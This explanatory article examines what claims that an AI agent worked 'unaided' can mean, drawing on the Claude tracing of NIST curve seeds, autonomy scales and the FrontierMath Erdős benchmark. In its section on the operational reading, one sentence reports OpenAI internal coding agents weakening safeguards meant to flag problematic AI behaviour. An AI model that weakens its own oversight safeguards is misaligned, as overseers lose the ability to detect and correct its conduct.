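# What "unaided" means when an AI agent writes and runs its own tools

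## What an AI agent does and what "unaided" can deny

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task by issuing commands, seeing the results and deciding what to do next. Developers use agents to fix software, run experiments and prove theorems, and they often report that an agent did such work "unaided", "autonomously" or "on its own". During this work, the agent usually writes its own programs, and it may also install software or read papers that other people wrote. Whether "unaided" is fair depends on which kind of aid the speaker means to rule out. The question arises for results as different as a proof about fluid flow and Claude's tracing of the seed numbers behind the NIST elliptic curves, a set of US cryptographic standards.

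### Models, agents and scaffolds

A model is the trained network that takes in text and produces text, including code and commands. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts models in this sense with agents, which keep track of what has happened so far, use tools and run in a loop. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The AI company Anthropic uses nearly the same definition in *Building effective agents*.

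A tool is anything the agent can call during its work, such as a code interpreter, a web search or a program it has just written. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses "tool call" for the response that sets a tool running. The model cannot run anything itself, so it writes a request in an agreed format. A surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model sees next. The core of this process can be very short. For tests of agents, Anthropic recommends a simple loop that alternates between calls to the model and calls to tools.

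The scaffold, which many developers call a harness, is the program that surrounds the model and gives it tools, memory, instructions and retries. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes scaffolds as the prompts, tools and control logic that let a model do this kind of task. People usually design the scaffold before the work starts. Anthropic reports that this design has a substantial effect on what an agent achieves in coding jobs that last hours; one of its scaffolds splits the job among a planner, a generator and an evaluator. A test of "an agent" therefore measures the scaffold and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, so "the model solved it" leaves out the scaffold's contribution.

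A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, from the first instruction to the final answer. The run log is the complete record of a run, including every instruction, command, result and outside source. Anthropic calls these a "trial" and a "transcript". Because a model's output varies from run to run, a single success means little unless the reader knows how many runs there were. An agent that succeeds in 10% of its runs has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 independent runs.

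Whether the word "agent" implies that nobody helped depends on the definition. OpenAI's press material for a 2025 developer event came close to implying this when it defined an agent as a system that can "do work independently on behalf of the user", a wording that Willison criticised as vague. Anthropic, by contrast, describes agents that pause for human feedback at checkpoints or when they get stuck, so on that usage an agent can receive plenty of help from people.

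### An invented run

Suppose a delivery company wants the shortest round trip through 40 addresses. A manager gives an agent the task and a file with the distance between every pair of addresses. The agent has a code interpreter and access to the web.

1. The scaffold sends the model the task and a list of the tools it may call.
2. The model asks to see the file, and the scaffold returns its contents.
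3. The model writes a program that passes the distances to a free route-planning library, a package of code that other programmers have published. Checking every possible round trip one by one is out of the question, since there are about 10<sup>46</sup> of them.
4. The scaffold runs the program, which stops with an error: the library is not on this computer.
5. The model asks to download the library. It also opens the library's documentation on the web to check the name of a command.
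6. The scaffold runs the corrected program, which prints a route of 212 kilometres.
7. The model writes up the route as its answer, and the loop ends.

The manager was at lunch throughout. Did the agent find the route unaided?

### Four separate denials

The word can deny at least four things, and the delivery run comes out differently on them.

- A person stepping in during the run. Nobody corrected the program, answered a question or told the agent to try again, so in this sense the agent worked unaided.
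- Outside information, meaning facts, papers or answers that the agent looked up. The agent read a page of documentation, so it had some, though not much.
- Outside software, meaning programs that the agent did not write. Here the aid was large, because the library did nearly all the work of finding the route.
- A method already known. Mathematicians have studied shortest round trips for decades, and the library contains their methods. The agent added nothing to them.

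Small differences in the story would change the answers. Without web access, the agent might have written its own route-finder from what the model had learned in training. It would then have used no outside library and looked nothing up, but the method would still be an old one. Or the agent might have come up with a new way to plan routes, but after the manager stepped in and told it to drop its first idea.

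Two of these denials are impossible to take literally. A model learns from text that people wrote, so everything it produces depends on outside information, and a claim that an agent used none can sensibly refer only to what it received during the run. Similarly, a claim that an agent used no outside programs doesn't cover the operating system it ran on.

OpenAI's 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is a mixed case. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) outlines the work. The agents constructed a solution that breaks down in finite time under a smooth external force, one of the outcomes that the official statement of this Millennium Prize problem allows. They did this about 88 hours after the experiment began, and formalising the proof and checking it in Lean, a proof-checking program, took another 17. The agents worked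 in groups, ran code and could read a stored copy of the web. Nearly 100 of them first spent about 50 hours on a related problem. Their result persuaded OpenAI to move agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and to pass useful findings between groups, and the effort grew to roughly 10,000 agents at once.

So the agents had access to outside information. Whether a person intervened depends on what counts as a run. If each agent's attempt is a separate run, OpenAI made its decision between runs. If the whole effort is one run, OpenAI changed the run's direction partway through.

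### Autonomy in operation and originality of method

Two of the four denials matter most in public claims, and readers easily confuse them. Autonomy in operation is the degree to which an agent works from instruction to answer without a person stepping in. Originality of method is the degree to which the decisive idea was absent from earlier work and from what the agent was told. Someone who hears that an agent "autonomously solved" a problem may well assume that it had a new idea, but the phrase means only that no person stepped in. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) grades systems by how much people intervene and warns that its levels do not by themselves measure intelligence or scientific merit.

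Cooking has all four combinations.

| | Known method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| No person stepped in | A cook alone in the kitchen follows a recipe from a book. | A cook alone in the kitchen invents a sauce that nobody has made before. |
| A person stepped in | A cook follows the recipe while a parent keeps correcting the heat. | A cook invents the sauce with a friend who tastes each attempt and suggests the next change. |

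A single test of AI systems in mathematics produced examples of both cells in the top row. In the First Proof project, mathematicians set research problems that they have solved but not yet published. For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers ran four systems on ten problems themselves, with no interaction after the start, and so could call the systems' autonomy "near-guaranteed". Three systems solved Problem 2, in discrete geometry, by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published for a similar question. Several of the solutions to that problem reused the earlier paper's phrasing and labels without citing it, which the organisers say would have counted as plagiarism in a human submission. On Problem 5, about equations with a random component, one system gave a correct proof by a novel route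 that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees.

The conditions were the same for both problems, so autonomy cannot explain the difference between them. The evidence for autonomy is stronger than the evidence for novelty, though. The organisers controlled the computers and could ensure that nobody intervened, but they relied on two or three expert referees per solution to judge novelty, and referees can miss an earlier paper.

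### The vocabulary of such claims

Five other expressions do similar duty to "unaided". The table gives their usual senses; "open" means that the expression leaves the matter undecided.

| Expression | Person stepping in | Outside information | Outside software | Known method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Denied | Open | Open | Open |
| End to end | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| From scratch | Open | Denied, in part | Denied, in programming | Open |
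| One-shot | Denied after the first instruction | Open | Open | Open |
| Without tools | Open | Denied, apart from training | Denied | Open |

None of the five normally rules out that the method was already known, so a developer who wants to claim that the idea is new has to say so separately.

"Autonomous" and "on its own" usually mean without human help. The first round of *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) asked what AI systems could solve "on their own, without an expert in the loop", but let them search the internet freely. The paper concedes that skill at solving problems is hard to tell from skill at searching. *ReasFlow* (2026) applies "fully autonomous" to a research paper produced by Aletheia, an agent that drafts, checks and revises its own proofs. Usage varies, however. The highest level of autonomy in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) still includes a researcher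 who occasionally checks in and corrects the course. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) distinguishes discoveries made by searching a predetermined space from those an AI makes "on its own", which are the paper's main interest.

The wording also becomes less precise as others repeat a claim. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks "without human intervention", up from 23% in March, counting tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), on the technology site TechRadar, repeated the 46% figure, but its page title has "without human help" and its web address has "on their own". Help is broader than intervention, since a researcher who picks a suitable task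 and describes it well has helped, even without touching the run. An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), noted that people still set the company's research priorities, and that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one intervention.

"End to end" usually describes how much of a job something covers, not whether people were involved. Anthropic uses it for technical tasks such as building the core of an operating system from its source code. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) uses it for complete mathematical arguments, as opposed to short answers. An agent can do a job end to end with a person helping it throughout, so strictly, calling a job "end to end" implies none of the four denials.

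Programmers say "from scratch" when they start without existing code, so the phrase rules out outside software. The nearest equivalent in mathematics is "MathZero", a thought experiment in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* about a system that would start from the foundations alone and have to rediscover the rest of human mathematics. Most of its results would already be known, so even working with almost no outside information does not imply that the results are new.

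In machine learning, "one-shot" is a technical term for a prompt with one worked example. In claims about agents, it means that the system got one instruction and no follow-up. Abouzaid and colleagues define it for their second round as "no further interaction". A one-shot run can still involve a lot of work, since their rules allowed each system 24 hours and any number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), and the systems could fetch papers from the web. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026) describes a typical demonstration, in which an agent builds a web browser from a single prompt over five or six hours. The audience sees the prompt and the browser, but usually not the scaffold that kept the agent going.

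"Without tools" places the strictest limits of the five on what happens during the run, leaving only the model and what it learned in training. It rules out web search and downloaded libraries. It also rules out running self-written programs, because a code interpreter is itself a tool. An agent that writes and runs its own code has therefore used tools, even if nobody helped it.

### Three views of what the claim should mean

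People who argue over such claims tend to hold one of three views. Some say "unaided" should mean only that no person stepped in between the instruction and the answer, so the delivery agent qualifies even though it used a library. Others say the method has to be new, so the agent fails because it used a standard technique that other people had programmed. A third group rejects a yes-or-no answer and says an honest report would divide the credit for the 212-kilometre route among the agent, the library's programmers, the mathematicians whose methods they used, and the people who built the model and its scaffold.

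## How Claude traced the seeds of the NIST elliptic curves

The delivery route example was invented, but a real case from October 2026 raises the same disputes. An internal research version of Claude, Anthropic's model, worked out in under half an hour where some unexplained numbers in a US cryptographic standard had come from. Cryptographers had wondered about them for more than two decades. Claude wrote its own search program and relied on mathematics that other people had published. Ten Anthropic employees then claimed a prize for the answer.

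### What a curve seed is

An elliptic curve, as cryptographers use the term, is the set of points that satisfy a certain kind of equation. For the curves in this case, Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, gives it as

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

where p is a large prime number and "mod p" means that only the remainder after division by p counts. The designer of a curve has to choose the number b. Computers use such curves for digital signatures, which prove that a message came from the holder of a secret key, and a signature is safe only if nobody can work back from the public numbers to the secret one. Nearly every b should give a safe curve. A designer who knew of some rare, weak kind of curve, however, could choose b so as to land on one.

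A seed is a partial safeguard against this. The designer puts an arbitrary 160-bit number, the seed, through a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can steer the result. The output determines b. Anyone with the seed can repeat the calculation and confirm that the designer did not pick b directly. But the designer could still have tried a great many seeds in private and published one that happened to give a weak curve. Owen (2026) points out in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* that a published seed is reassuring only if people also know where it came from.

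The US standards institute NIST adopted its elliptic curves in 2000, including P-192, P-224, P-256, P-384 and P-521. The number in each name is the size of the prime p in bits. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds "with no explanation or justification", according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026).

The NSA's record made this worse because the agency had put a backdoor, a hidden weakness that only it could exploit, into a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Cook writes that concern about the seeds grew after Edward Snowden's revelations about the agency. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) assessed how much work it would take to sabotage a curve standard. In the paper, a central authority called Jerry produces a curve along with supporting data that make it acceptable to the public. The NIST seeds are an example of such data.

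Most specialists were less worried. The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes had argued that the NSA could have exploited the seeds only if it knew of a large class of weak curves that everyone else had missed for decades. The doubts persisted, mainly among people outside the field.

### The search for a joke phrase

"Jerry" was Jerry Solinas of the NSA. In September 2014 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein emailed him to ask where the seeds had come from. According to Cook, Solinas replied that they were hashes of a humorous English message, but that he had forgotten both the message and the exact procedure. Anthropic quotes a recollection that the message was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and that a colleague, Bob Reiter, had written the code. Reiter did not remember the details either. Solinas died in early 2023.

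The story gave people something to look for. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, but anyone can guess an input, hash it and check whether the result matches a seed. The searchers assumed that the phrase came with a counter, since most seeds do not yield a usable curve and the NSA must have needed hundreds of tries for each one. The security researcher Steve Weis collected what was known in a 2023 article. That October, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda appealed to people who crack passwords in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*. He offered $12,288 for the inputs behind the five seeds, or three times as much if the winner gave the money to charity. He and eleven other contributors put up the money. The terms allowed any method, including brute force, clever guessing and tracking down former NSA employees.

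A 2023 episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, with Weis as the guest, predicted that if the phrase proved to be an intelligible English sentence, all serious concern about the seeds would end. Nobody found such a sentence. Owen reports that Anthropic employees were among those who had tried.

Valsorda warned in 2023 that human memory is fallible and that details of the recollections might be wrong. There had in fact been no phrase, so the error was larger than a detail.

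### The generator behind the seeds

The seeds came from a random number generator in the C library, the standard collection of routines for programs written in the language C. Such a generator produces numbers that look random but follow from a starting value. This one keeps a single 48-bit number, called its state, and updates it by the rule

X(n+1) = (aX(n) + c) mod 2<sup>48</sup>

with a = 25,214,903,917 and c = 11. Taking the result mod 2<sup>48</sup> means keeping only its last 48 binary digits.

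A program starts the generator by calling a routine named srand48 with a number s of up to 32 bits. The routine puts s in the top 32 bits of the state and a fixed value, 13,070, in the bottom 16, so that

X(0) = 65,536 × s + 13,070.

Programmers often set s from the computer's clock. Unix systems count time in seconds since the start of 1970, so 871696354 is 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. A generator seeded at that moment starts with the state 57,127,492,268,814.

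Every later call advances the state by one step. The routine lrand48 then returns the top 31 bits as a whole number, while drand48 returns the state as a fraction between 0 and 1. Owen names lrand48 as the source of the seeds, whereas Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, names drand48. They hardly disagree, since both routines use the same state and the same rule.

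Generators of this type work well for simulations but are poor at protecting secrets, because anyone who learns the state can run the rule in either direction. For example, the rule X(n+1) = (5X(n) + 3) mod 16, starting at 7, gives 6, 1 and then 8. To reverse the last step, we subtract 3 from 8 to get 5, then multiply by 13 to get 65, which leaves the previous state, 1, as the remainder when divided by 16. Multiplying by 13 undoes multiplying by 5 because 5 × 13 is 1 more than a multiple of 16. The multiplier in the real generator can be undone in the same way.

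### The run

In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave Claude the problem without mentioning the phrase theory, according to *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026). This kept a false lead out of the prompt, but the theory may still have been in Claude's training text, since Weis and Valsorda had both published it three years earlier.

Claude instead asked what software someone would have used for this job in the late 1990s. It guessed that the program had used a random number generator from a C library of the period. According to Owen, Claude then wrote a scanner that tested whether pieces of each seed looked like consecutive outputs of such a generator.

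The first clue was a pattern of zeros. A 160-bit seed divides into five words of 32 bits, and in some seeds the top bit of every word was zero. This is what lrand48 would leave behind, because it returns only 31 bits and the 32nd stays empty. One of the seeds, for a curve called B-233, reads

74D59FF0 7F6B413D 0EA14B34 4B20A2DB 049B50C3

in hexadecimal notation, where a word whose first digit is below 8 has a top bit of zero. All five words qualify.

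NIST published ten seeds, five for the P curves and five for a less used family known as binary curves. In four of them, the top five bits are all zero. A random seed has this pattern with probability 1/32, so the chance that at least four of ten random seeds would have it is 1 in 5,810, the figure Anthropic gave. The pattern is a good clue but not proof, especially since Claude may have tested many others before finding it.

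All four of those seeds belong to binary curves, which the bounty did not cover, but Valsorda had listed them in 2023 and advised searchers to try them too.

The seeds of the P curves were harder to trace because the NSA's program had kept only eight bits of each output. Each seed was made from twenty outputs, so Claude had to recover a 48-bit state from eight bits of each of the twenty states that followed it. It used LLL, a lattice algorithm that Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published in 1982. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The generator computes each state from the previous one by a fixed rule, so the possible sequences of twenty states form such a grid. The known bits confine the true sequence to a small region, and LLL finds the grid point inside it. Cryptographers had long used lattice methods against generators that reveal only part of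 each output.

After recovering a state, Claude stepped the generator backwards, looking for a state of the form srand48 produces, in which the bottom 16 bits equal 13,070. A match is weak evidence by itself, because those bits repeat every 65,536 steps, so any state will reach that value if stepped back far enough. For P-224, whose seed lies about 140,000 outputs into its sequence, there are two false matches before the real starting state. The dates are stronger evidence. A 32-bit clock covers 136 years, yet all ten seeds for prime curves, five from NIST and five from an earlier banking standard called ANSI X9.62, led back to times between May 1997 and April 1998. Solinas reportedly did the work in 1997.

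The strongest evidence is that the recovered states reproduce all 160 bits of the seeds, as Antipov (2026) emphasises in *Claude за полчаса раскрыл тайну чисел от АНБ*. A 48-bit state can produce at most 2<sup>48</sup> of the 2<sup>160</sup> possible seeds. Ten seeds fit, although a random seed would fit some state with a probability of at most 1 in 2<sup>112</sup>.

Claude initially traced the four binary-curve seeds to February 1984, which is far too early. Doubling the timestamps gives 17 April 1998, so Anthropic suggests that the program may have halved the clock reading. Claude also explained the base points of some curves, which nobody had previously done for any NIST curve. A base point is the fixed point from which users of a curve calculate their public keys. Owen reports that the base points of six curves from May 1997, including P-192, came from the random number generator in FreeLIP,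 a library for arithmetic with large numbers. Arjen Lenstra, one of the three inventors of LLL, wrote FreeLIP.

### Valsorda's check

The ten employees submitted their claim on 15 October 2026, at 01:07:51 UTC. Valsorda wrote his own version of the NSA's procedure in the programming language Go to test the claim. His program passes a timestamp to srand48, takes one byte at a time and tries each group of 20 bytes as a seed. It accepts a seed that gives a valid curve under the ANSI rules, and may then continue looking for another.

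All ten seeds come from six timestamps. The numbers in brackets give each seed's place in its sequence, and the last column counts valid seeds that came before the last published one but never appeared in a standard.

| Number given to srand48 | Time (UTC) | Published seeds | Valid seeds left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 863711343 | 15 May 1997, 15:49:03 | prime239v1 (2,185), prime239v2 (2,320), prime239v3 (3,048) | 5 |
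| 863966734 | 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | P-192 (139), prime192v3 (5,228), prime192v2 (6,013) | 2 |
| 871002724 | 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | P-521 (1,136) | 0 |
| 871696354 | 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | P-256 (1,842) | 1 |
| 872952608 | 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | P-384 (2,688) | 0 |
| 891607927 | 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | P-224 (7,026) | 3 |

For P-256, then, the program threw away 1,841 candidates, or 36,820 bytes, and the next 20 bytes were the seed that NIST published.

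Valsorda accepted the claim, although his announcement had asked for the inputs to a hash and there were none. The prize rose to $36,864 because the winners donated it to the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit behind the certificate service Let's Encrypt. Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, thanked them on ISRG's behalf.

His check is about as conclusive as a check can be, and anyone with the timestamps can repeat it. But it shows only that the answer is right. The code would print the same seeds whether Claude had found the timestamps alone, ten people had guided it at every step, or Reiter had come across an old backup.

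### What remains unexplained

The valid seeds in the last column of the table are the main question left open. Valsorda found that the NSA's program must have applied two tests beyond those in the ANSI rules. The first, which is fairly clear, rejected a seed if the number of points on the curve had more bits than p. The second is unknown, and it removed about half of the remaining seeds. For P-256, candidate 876 would have served as well as candidate 1,842. Valsorda considered several explanations, including a bug that gave the wrong result half the time, but none fitted well.

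There was little room to plant a backdoor here by skipping a good curve to reach a bad one. Even if the NSA could have chosen any second in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 usable candidates after it, it would have had about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. Bernstein and the cryptographer Tanja Lange had described a way to plant a weak curve, but it needed 70 bits. Antipov notes that the finding still doesn't prove mathematically that nobody sought a hidden property.

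The seed of one binary curve, B-163, and the base points of P-224, P-256, P-384 and P-521 also remain unexplained, though these gaps are smaller.

None of this shows how strong elliptic-curve cryptography is in general. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) reports that Anthropic identified a weakness in it that same October and that OpenAI largely reproduced the result in November.

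### Who or what supplied each ingredient

Three accounts of the same work credit it differently. Anthropic's headline credits Claude. Valsorda's post credits ten Anthropic employees by name, including Nicholas Carlini, Amir Omidi and Steve Weis, and does not mention Claude. Antipov writes that researchers recovered the origin of the seeds with the help of an internal version of Claude.

Some of the ten had a long history with the puzzle. Weis had written the article that inspired the bounty, which Omidi had helped to fund.

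| Ingredient | Who or what supplied it |
|---|---|
| The seeds | The NSA, through the NIST and ANSI standards |
| A well-defined public puzzle | Weis, Valsorda and the other contributors to the bounty |
| The choice of problem and the instruction | An Anthropic employee |
| The decision to leave out the phrase theory | The same employee |
| The model | Anthropic, using text that many other people wrote |
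| The guess that the source was a C-library generator | Claude |
| The scanner | Claude |
| The definition of the generator | The authors of the C library |
| The method for recovering a state | Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász, and the cryptographers who applied lattices to such generators |
| The decision to use that method here | Claude |
| The generator behind six base points | Arjen Lenstra, in FreeLIP |
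| The independent check | Valsorda |

This evidence suggests that Claude had the decisive idea, which was to ask what ordinary software would have produced the seeds, while human searchers were hashing jokes. The tools used to turn the idea into an answer were mostly old. Cook is less impressed by the idea and regards even the search for possibilities to test as a higher-level form of brute force.

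Valsorda's and Antipov's accounts both omit several facts that would help settle whether the work was unaided. One is the number of attempts, since the half-hour run may have followed failed ones.

Another question is whether Claude had web access. Nobody had published the answer, so Claude could not have looked it up, but it could have found Weis's article, the generator's documentation or a ready-made implementation of LLL online.

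The full prompt matters because it would show whether Claude was given the zeros that revealed the generator. Those zeros were in the binary-curve seeds, which were not part of the bounty. An employee who pasted in all the seeds from Valsorda's list would have unknowingly given Claude the clue. If the prompt contained only the five eligible seeds, Claude had to think of looking at the others and then recall or find them.

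The accounts also leave open what the ten employees did. They may have steered the run, or they may only have checked the result, written it up and sent the email.

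## The view that unaided means no person stepped in

On the operational reading, a result is unaided if no person gave the agent information, corrected it or made a decision for it between the first instruction and the final answer. Whatever the agent did in between counts as its own work. Whether Claude's work on the NIST seeds was unaided therefore depends only on whether any of the ten Anthropic employees intervened in one of these ways. The borrowed lattice algorithm makes no difference, and neither would any web pages Claude read.

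### Why read the word this way

An intervention is easy to observe. If a person messages an agent during a run, the message appears in the run log, where others can count it later. Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, collected 4,782 sessions of software engineers using coding agents in JetBrains programming tools, and found that a third contained at least three user messages. Nobody can count originality this way, so First Proof needed expert referees to judge it.

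This reading is also consistent with how we already treat people. A mathematician who writes a program to check ten thousand cases normally says "I proved it", and colleagues don't object that the computer helped. *The Agentic Researcher* lists the human role as "Everything" at the lowest level of its scale, where the researcher uses no AI but does use mathematical software and custom code. If a program counts as part of the mathematician's own work, it is hard to see why an agent's program should not count as part of the agent's.

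For employers, the useful fact about a task is whether a person had to spend time on it. The evaluation group METR built a measure around this idea. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time, regardless of originality. They timed human experts on the tasks and put the best models of early 2025 at around 110 minutes. Models have since moved well beyond that, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that such capabilities are getting harder to measure.

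Human interventions matter more as people delegate more work to agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or about 46 hours, per researcher per day in October 2026. One person can oversee that much work only if most of it needs no attention.

The argument from risk is similar. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI disclosed, in an incident report on 20 October, that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. The safeguards were weaker whether the agents had used a new method or a known one. But this argument works better for past harm than for future harm. Defenders can prepare for known methods of attack, so an agent that can invent new ones is more dangerous than one that can't, and counting interventions does not distinguish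 the two.

### A scale with five levels

Several groups have published scales of autonomy. The one in *The Agentic Researcher*, a guide to using AI in mathematics and machine learning, runs from Level 0 to Level 4.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Classical | Nothing | All the work, with ordinary software and custom code |
| 1. Consultant | Explains concepts, suggests papers and ideas in a chat | Asks the questions and evaluates the answers |
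| 2. Typist | Writes code or text but does not run it | Accepts, edits or rejects every piece |
| 3. Collaborator | Carries out a whole task, running code and fixing errors | Describes the task, reviews the result, assigns the next task |
| 4. Research associate | Runs one experiment after another for hours or days | Sets the direction, inspects reports, corrects the course |

At Level 3, unlike Level 2, the AI can run what it writes and respond to the results. At Level 4, it also no longer waits for a person between experiments. One project can use different levels for different tasks.

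A Level 4 project begins with a lot of human input. The researcher supplies the question, the software and data, and any earlier work, which may include failed strategies and promising directions. The agent asks clarifying questions and writes a plan, then starts work once the researcher approves it. In the longest session reported in the guide, the agent worked for more than 20 hours with no human intervention.

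Yet this top level allows periodic human correction, which the guide calls "an integral part of Level 4, not a fallback to Level 3". A researcher might leave an agent alone overnight, read its report in the morning and tell it to abandon one approach. On the operational reading, the overnight run was unaided but the project as a whole was not. "Level 4" describes a way of working together, so a developer who cites it has not said whether anyone intervened.

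### FrontierMath Erdős

The operational reading is easiest to apply when the people running a test rule out intervention in advance. That rarely happens with announcements about open problems in mathematics. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao observed that the evidence on AI and such problems has mostly "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote the remark and list Tao's four complaints:

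- Developers announce successes and not failures, so nobody knows the success rate.
- They often leave out the number of attempts and the cost.
- Readers cannot tell how much mathematicians guided the system.
- It is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems. Their benchmark, run by the research group Epoch AI, is an attempt to do better.

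Thomas Bloom maintains a website that catalogues the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. In August 2026 he went through the 652 that were still open and picked the ones he thought most interesting and difficult, a choice he calls personal and subjective. He included a problem only if a human solution would be worth a paper in a high-level journal. This gave him 68 conjectures from 65 numbered problems, because he and Adamczewski split two of the problems into parts.

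Each conjecture is a statement in Lean, and an agent succeeds by proving either the statement or its negation. Fifty of the statements came from an existing public library. Epoch produced the other 18 with an automated pipeline, and Bloom checked that they matched the original problems. A separate program tests each submission and rejects proofs that prove a slightly different statement, add an assumption, or redefine a term to make the problem trivial.

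No person guided the agents, which worked on computers without a network connection. They could write and run programs, use standard mathematical software, hand parts of the job to subagents and consult a stored collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Each agent had one attempt at each conjecture, and the attempt ended after $300 of spending or 72 hours of working time.

Epoch tested five models. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures (3%). The other four, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, resolved none.

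One of the two successes, problem 74, concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. To colour a graph, we give each point a colour so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues considered infinite graphs in which every finite piece needs only two colours once a few lines are removed. They suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the permitted number of removals grew with the size of the piece. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that three colours always suffice if that number grows slowly enough. The run cost $218 and took 15 hours.

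The other, problem 126, starts with a set of n whole numbers. We add every pair and count the different primes that divide the sums. The set {1, 2, 4}, for example, gives the sums 3, 5 and 6, which involve three primes: 2, 3 and 5. The conjecture was that the smallest possible count grows faster than the logarithm of n, and GPT-6 Astra proved it in 16 hours for $247.

Adamczewski and Bloom excluded a third success, a solution to problem 1, after recalculating its cost as $405, above the $300 limit. OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so Epoch's scaffold had used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which turned out to be about half as high. Runs that should have stopped at $300 therefore went on to between $545 and $572. The correction is imperfect, because an agent that had spent $300 still saw about $140 left in its budget and may have paced itself differently.

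Problem 1 is the oldest on the list. Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem" and dated it to 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which every selection of numbers has a different total. The largest number, 8, is half of 2<sup>4</sup>. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2<sup>n</sup>, and GPT-6 Astra showed that it can. This may be the most striking result of the run, and it received no more help than the other two. The 3% leaves it out because of the spending limit, which must be the same for every model to make the scores comparable.

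Epoch also gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the scaffold. It solved five of the 68 across the benchmark run and these attempts.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose selections all have different totals | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | Colouring graphs that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
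| 126 | Primes that divide the sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | Tree-shaped patterns in graphs with many lines | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many lines a graph can have while avoiding a pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, while the benchmark run cost roughly $20,000. Another 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures produced nothing. Without these figures, a reader who heard that GPT-6 Astra had solved problem 548 "autonomously" would not know that it had failed twice.

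The 3% soon became a poor guide to what AI could do with these problems. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The count doesn't measure autonomy, because it includes any solutions that people found without AI. For some solutions from its own runs, Epoch has published the full transcript, with the model's reasoning and the code it ran, so readers can check that nobody intervened.

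### OpenAI's figures for everyday research

Outside a benchmark, people can interrupt an agent at any time, so someone has to work out afterwards which tasks succeeded without them. OpenAI did this for its own researchers in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026. "Unaided" here means that the agent completed the task a researcher had given it, with no human intervention along the way.

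| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the type of work. EconoTimes reports that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and on 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

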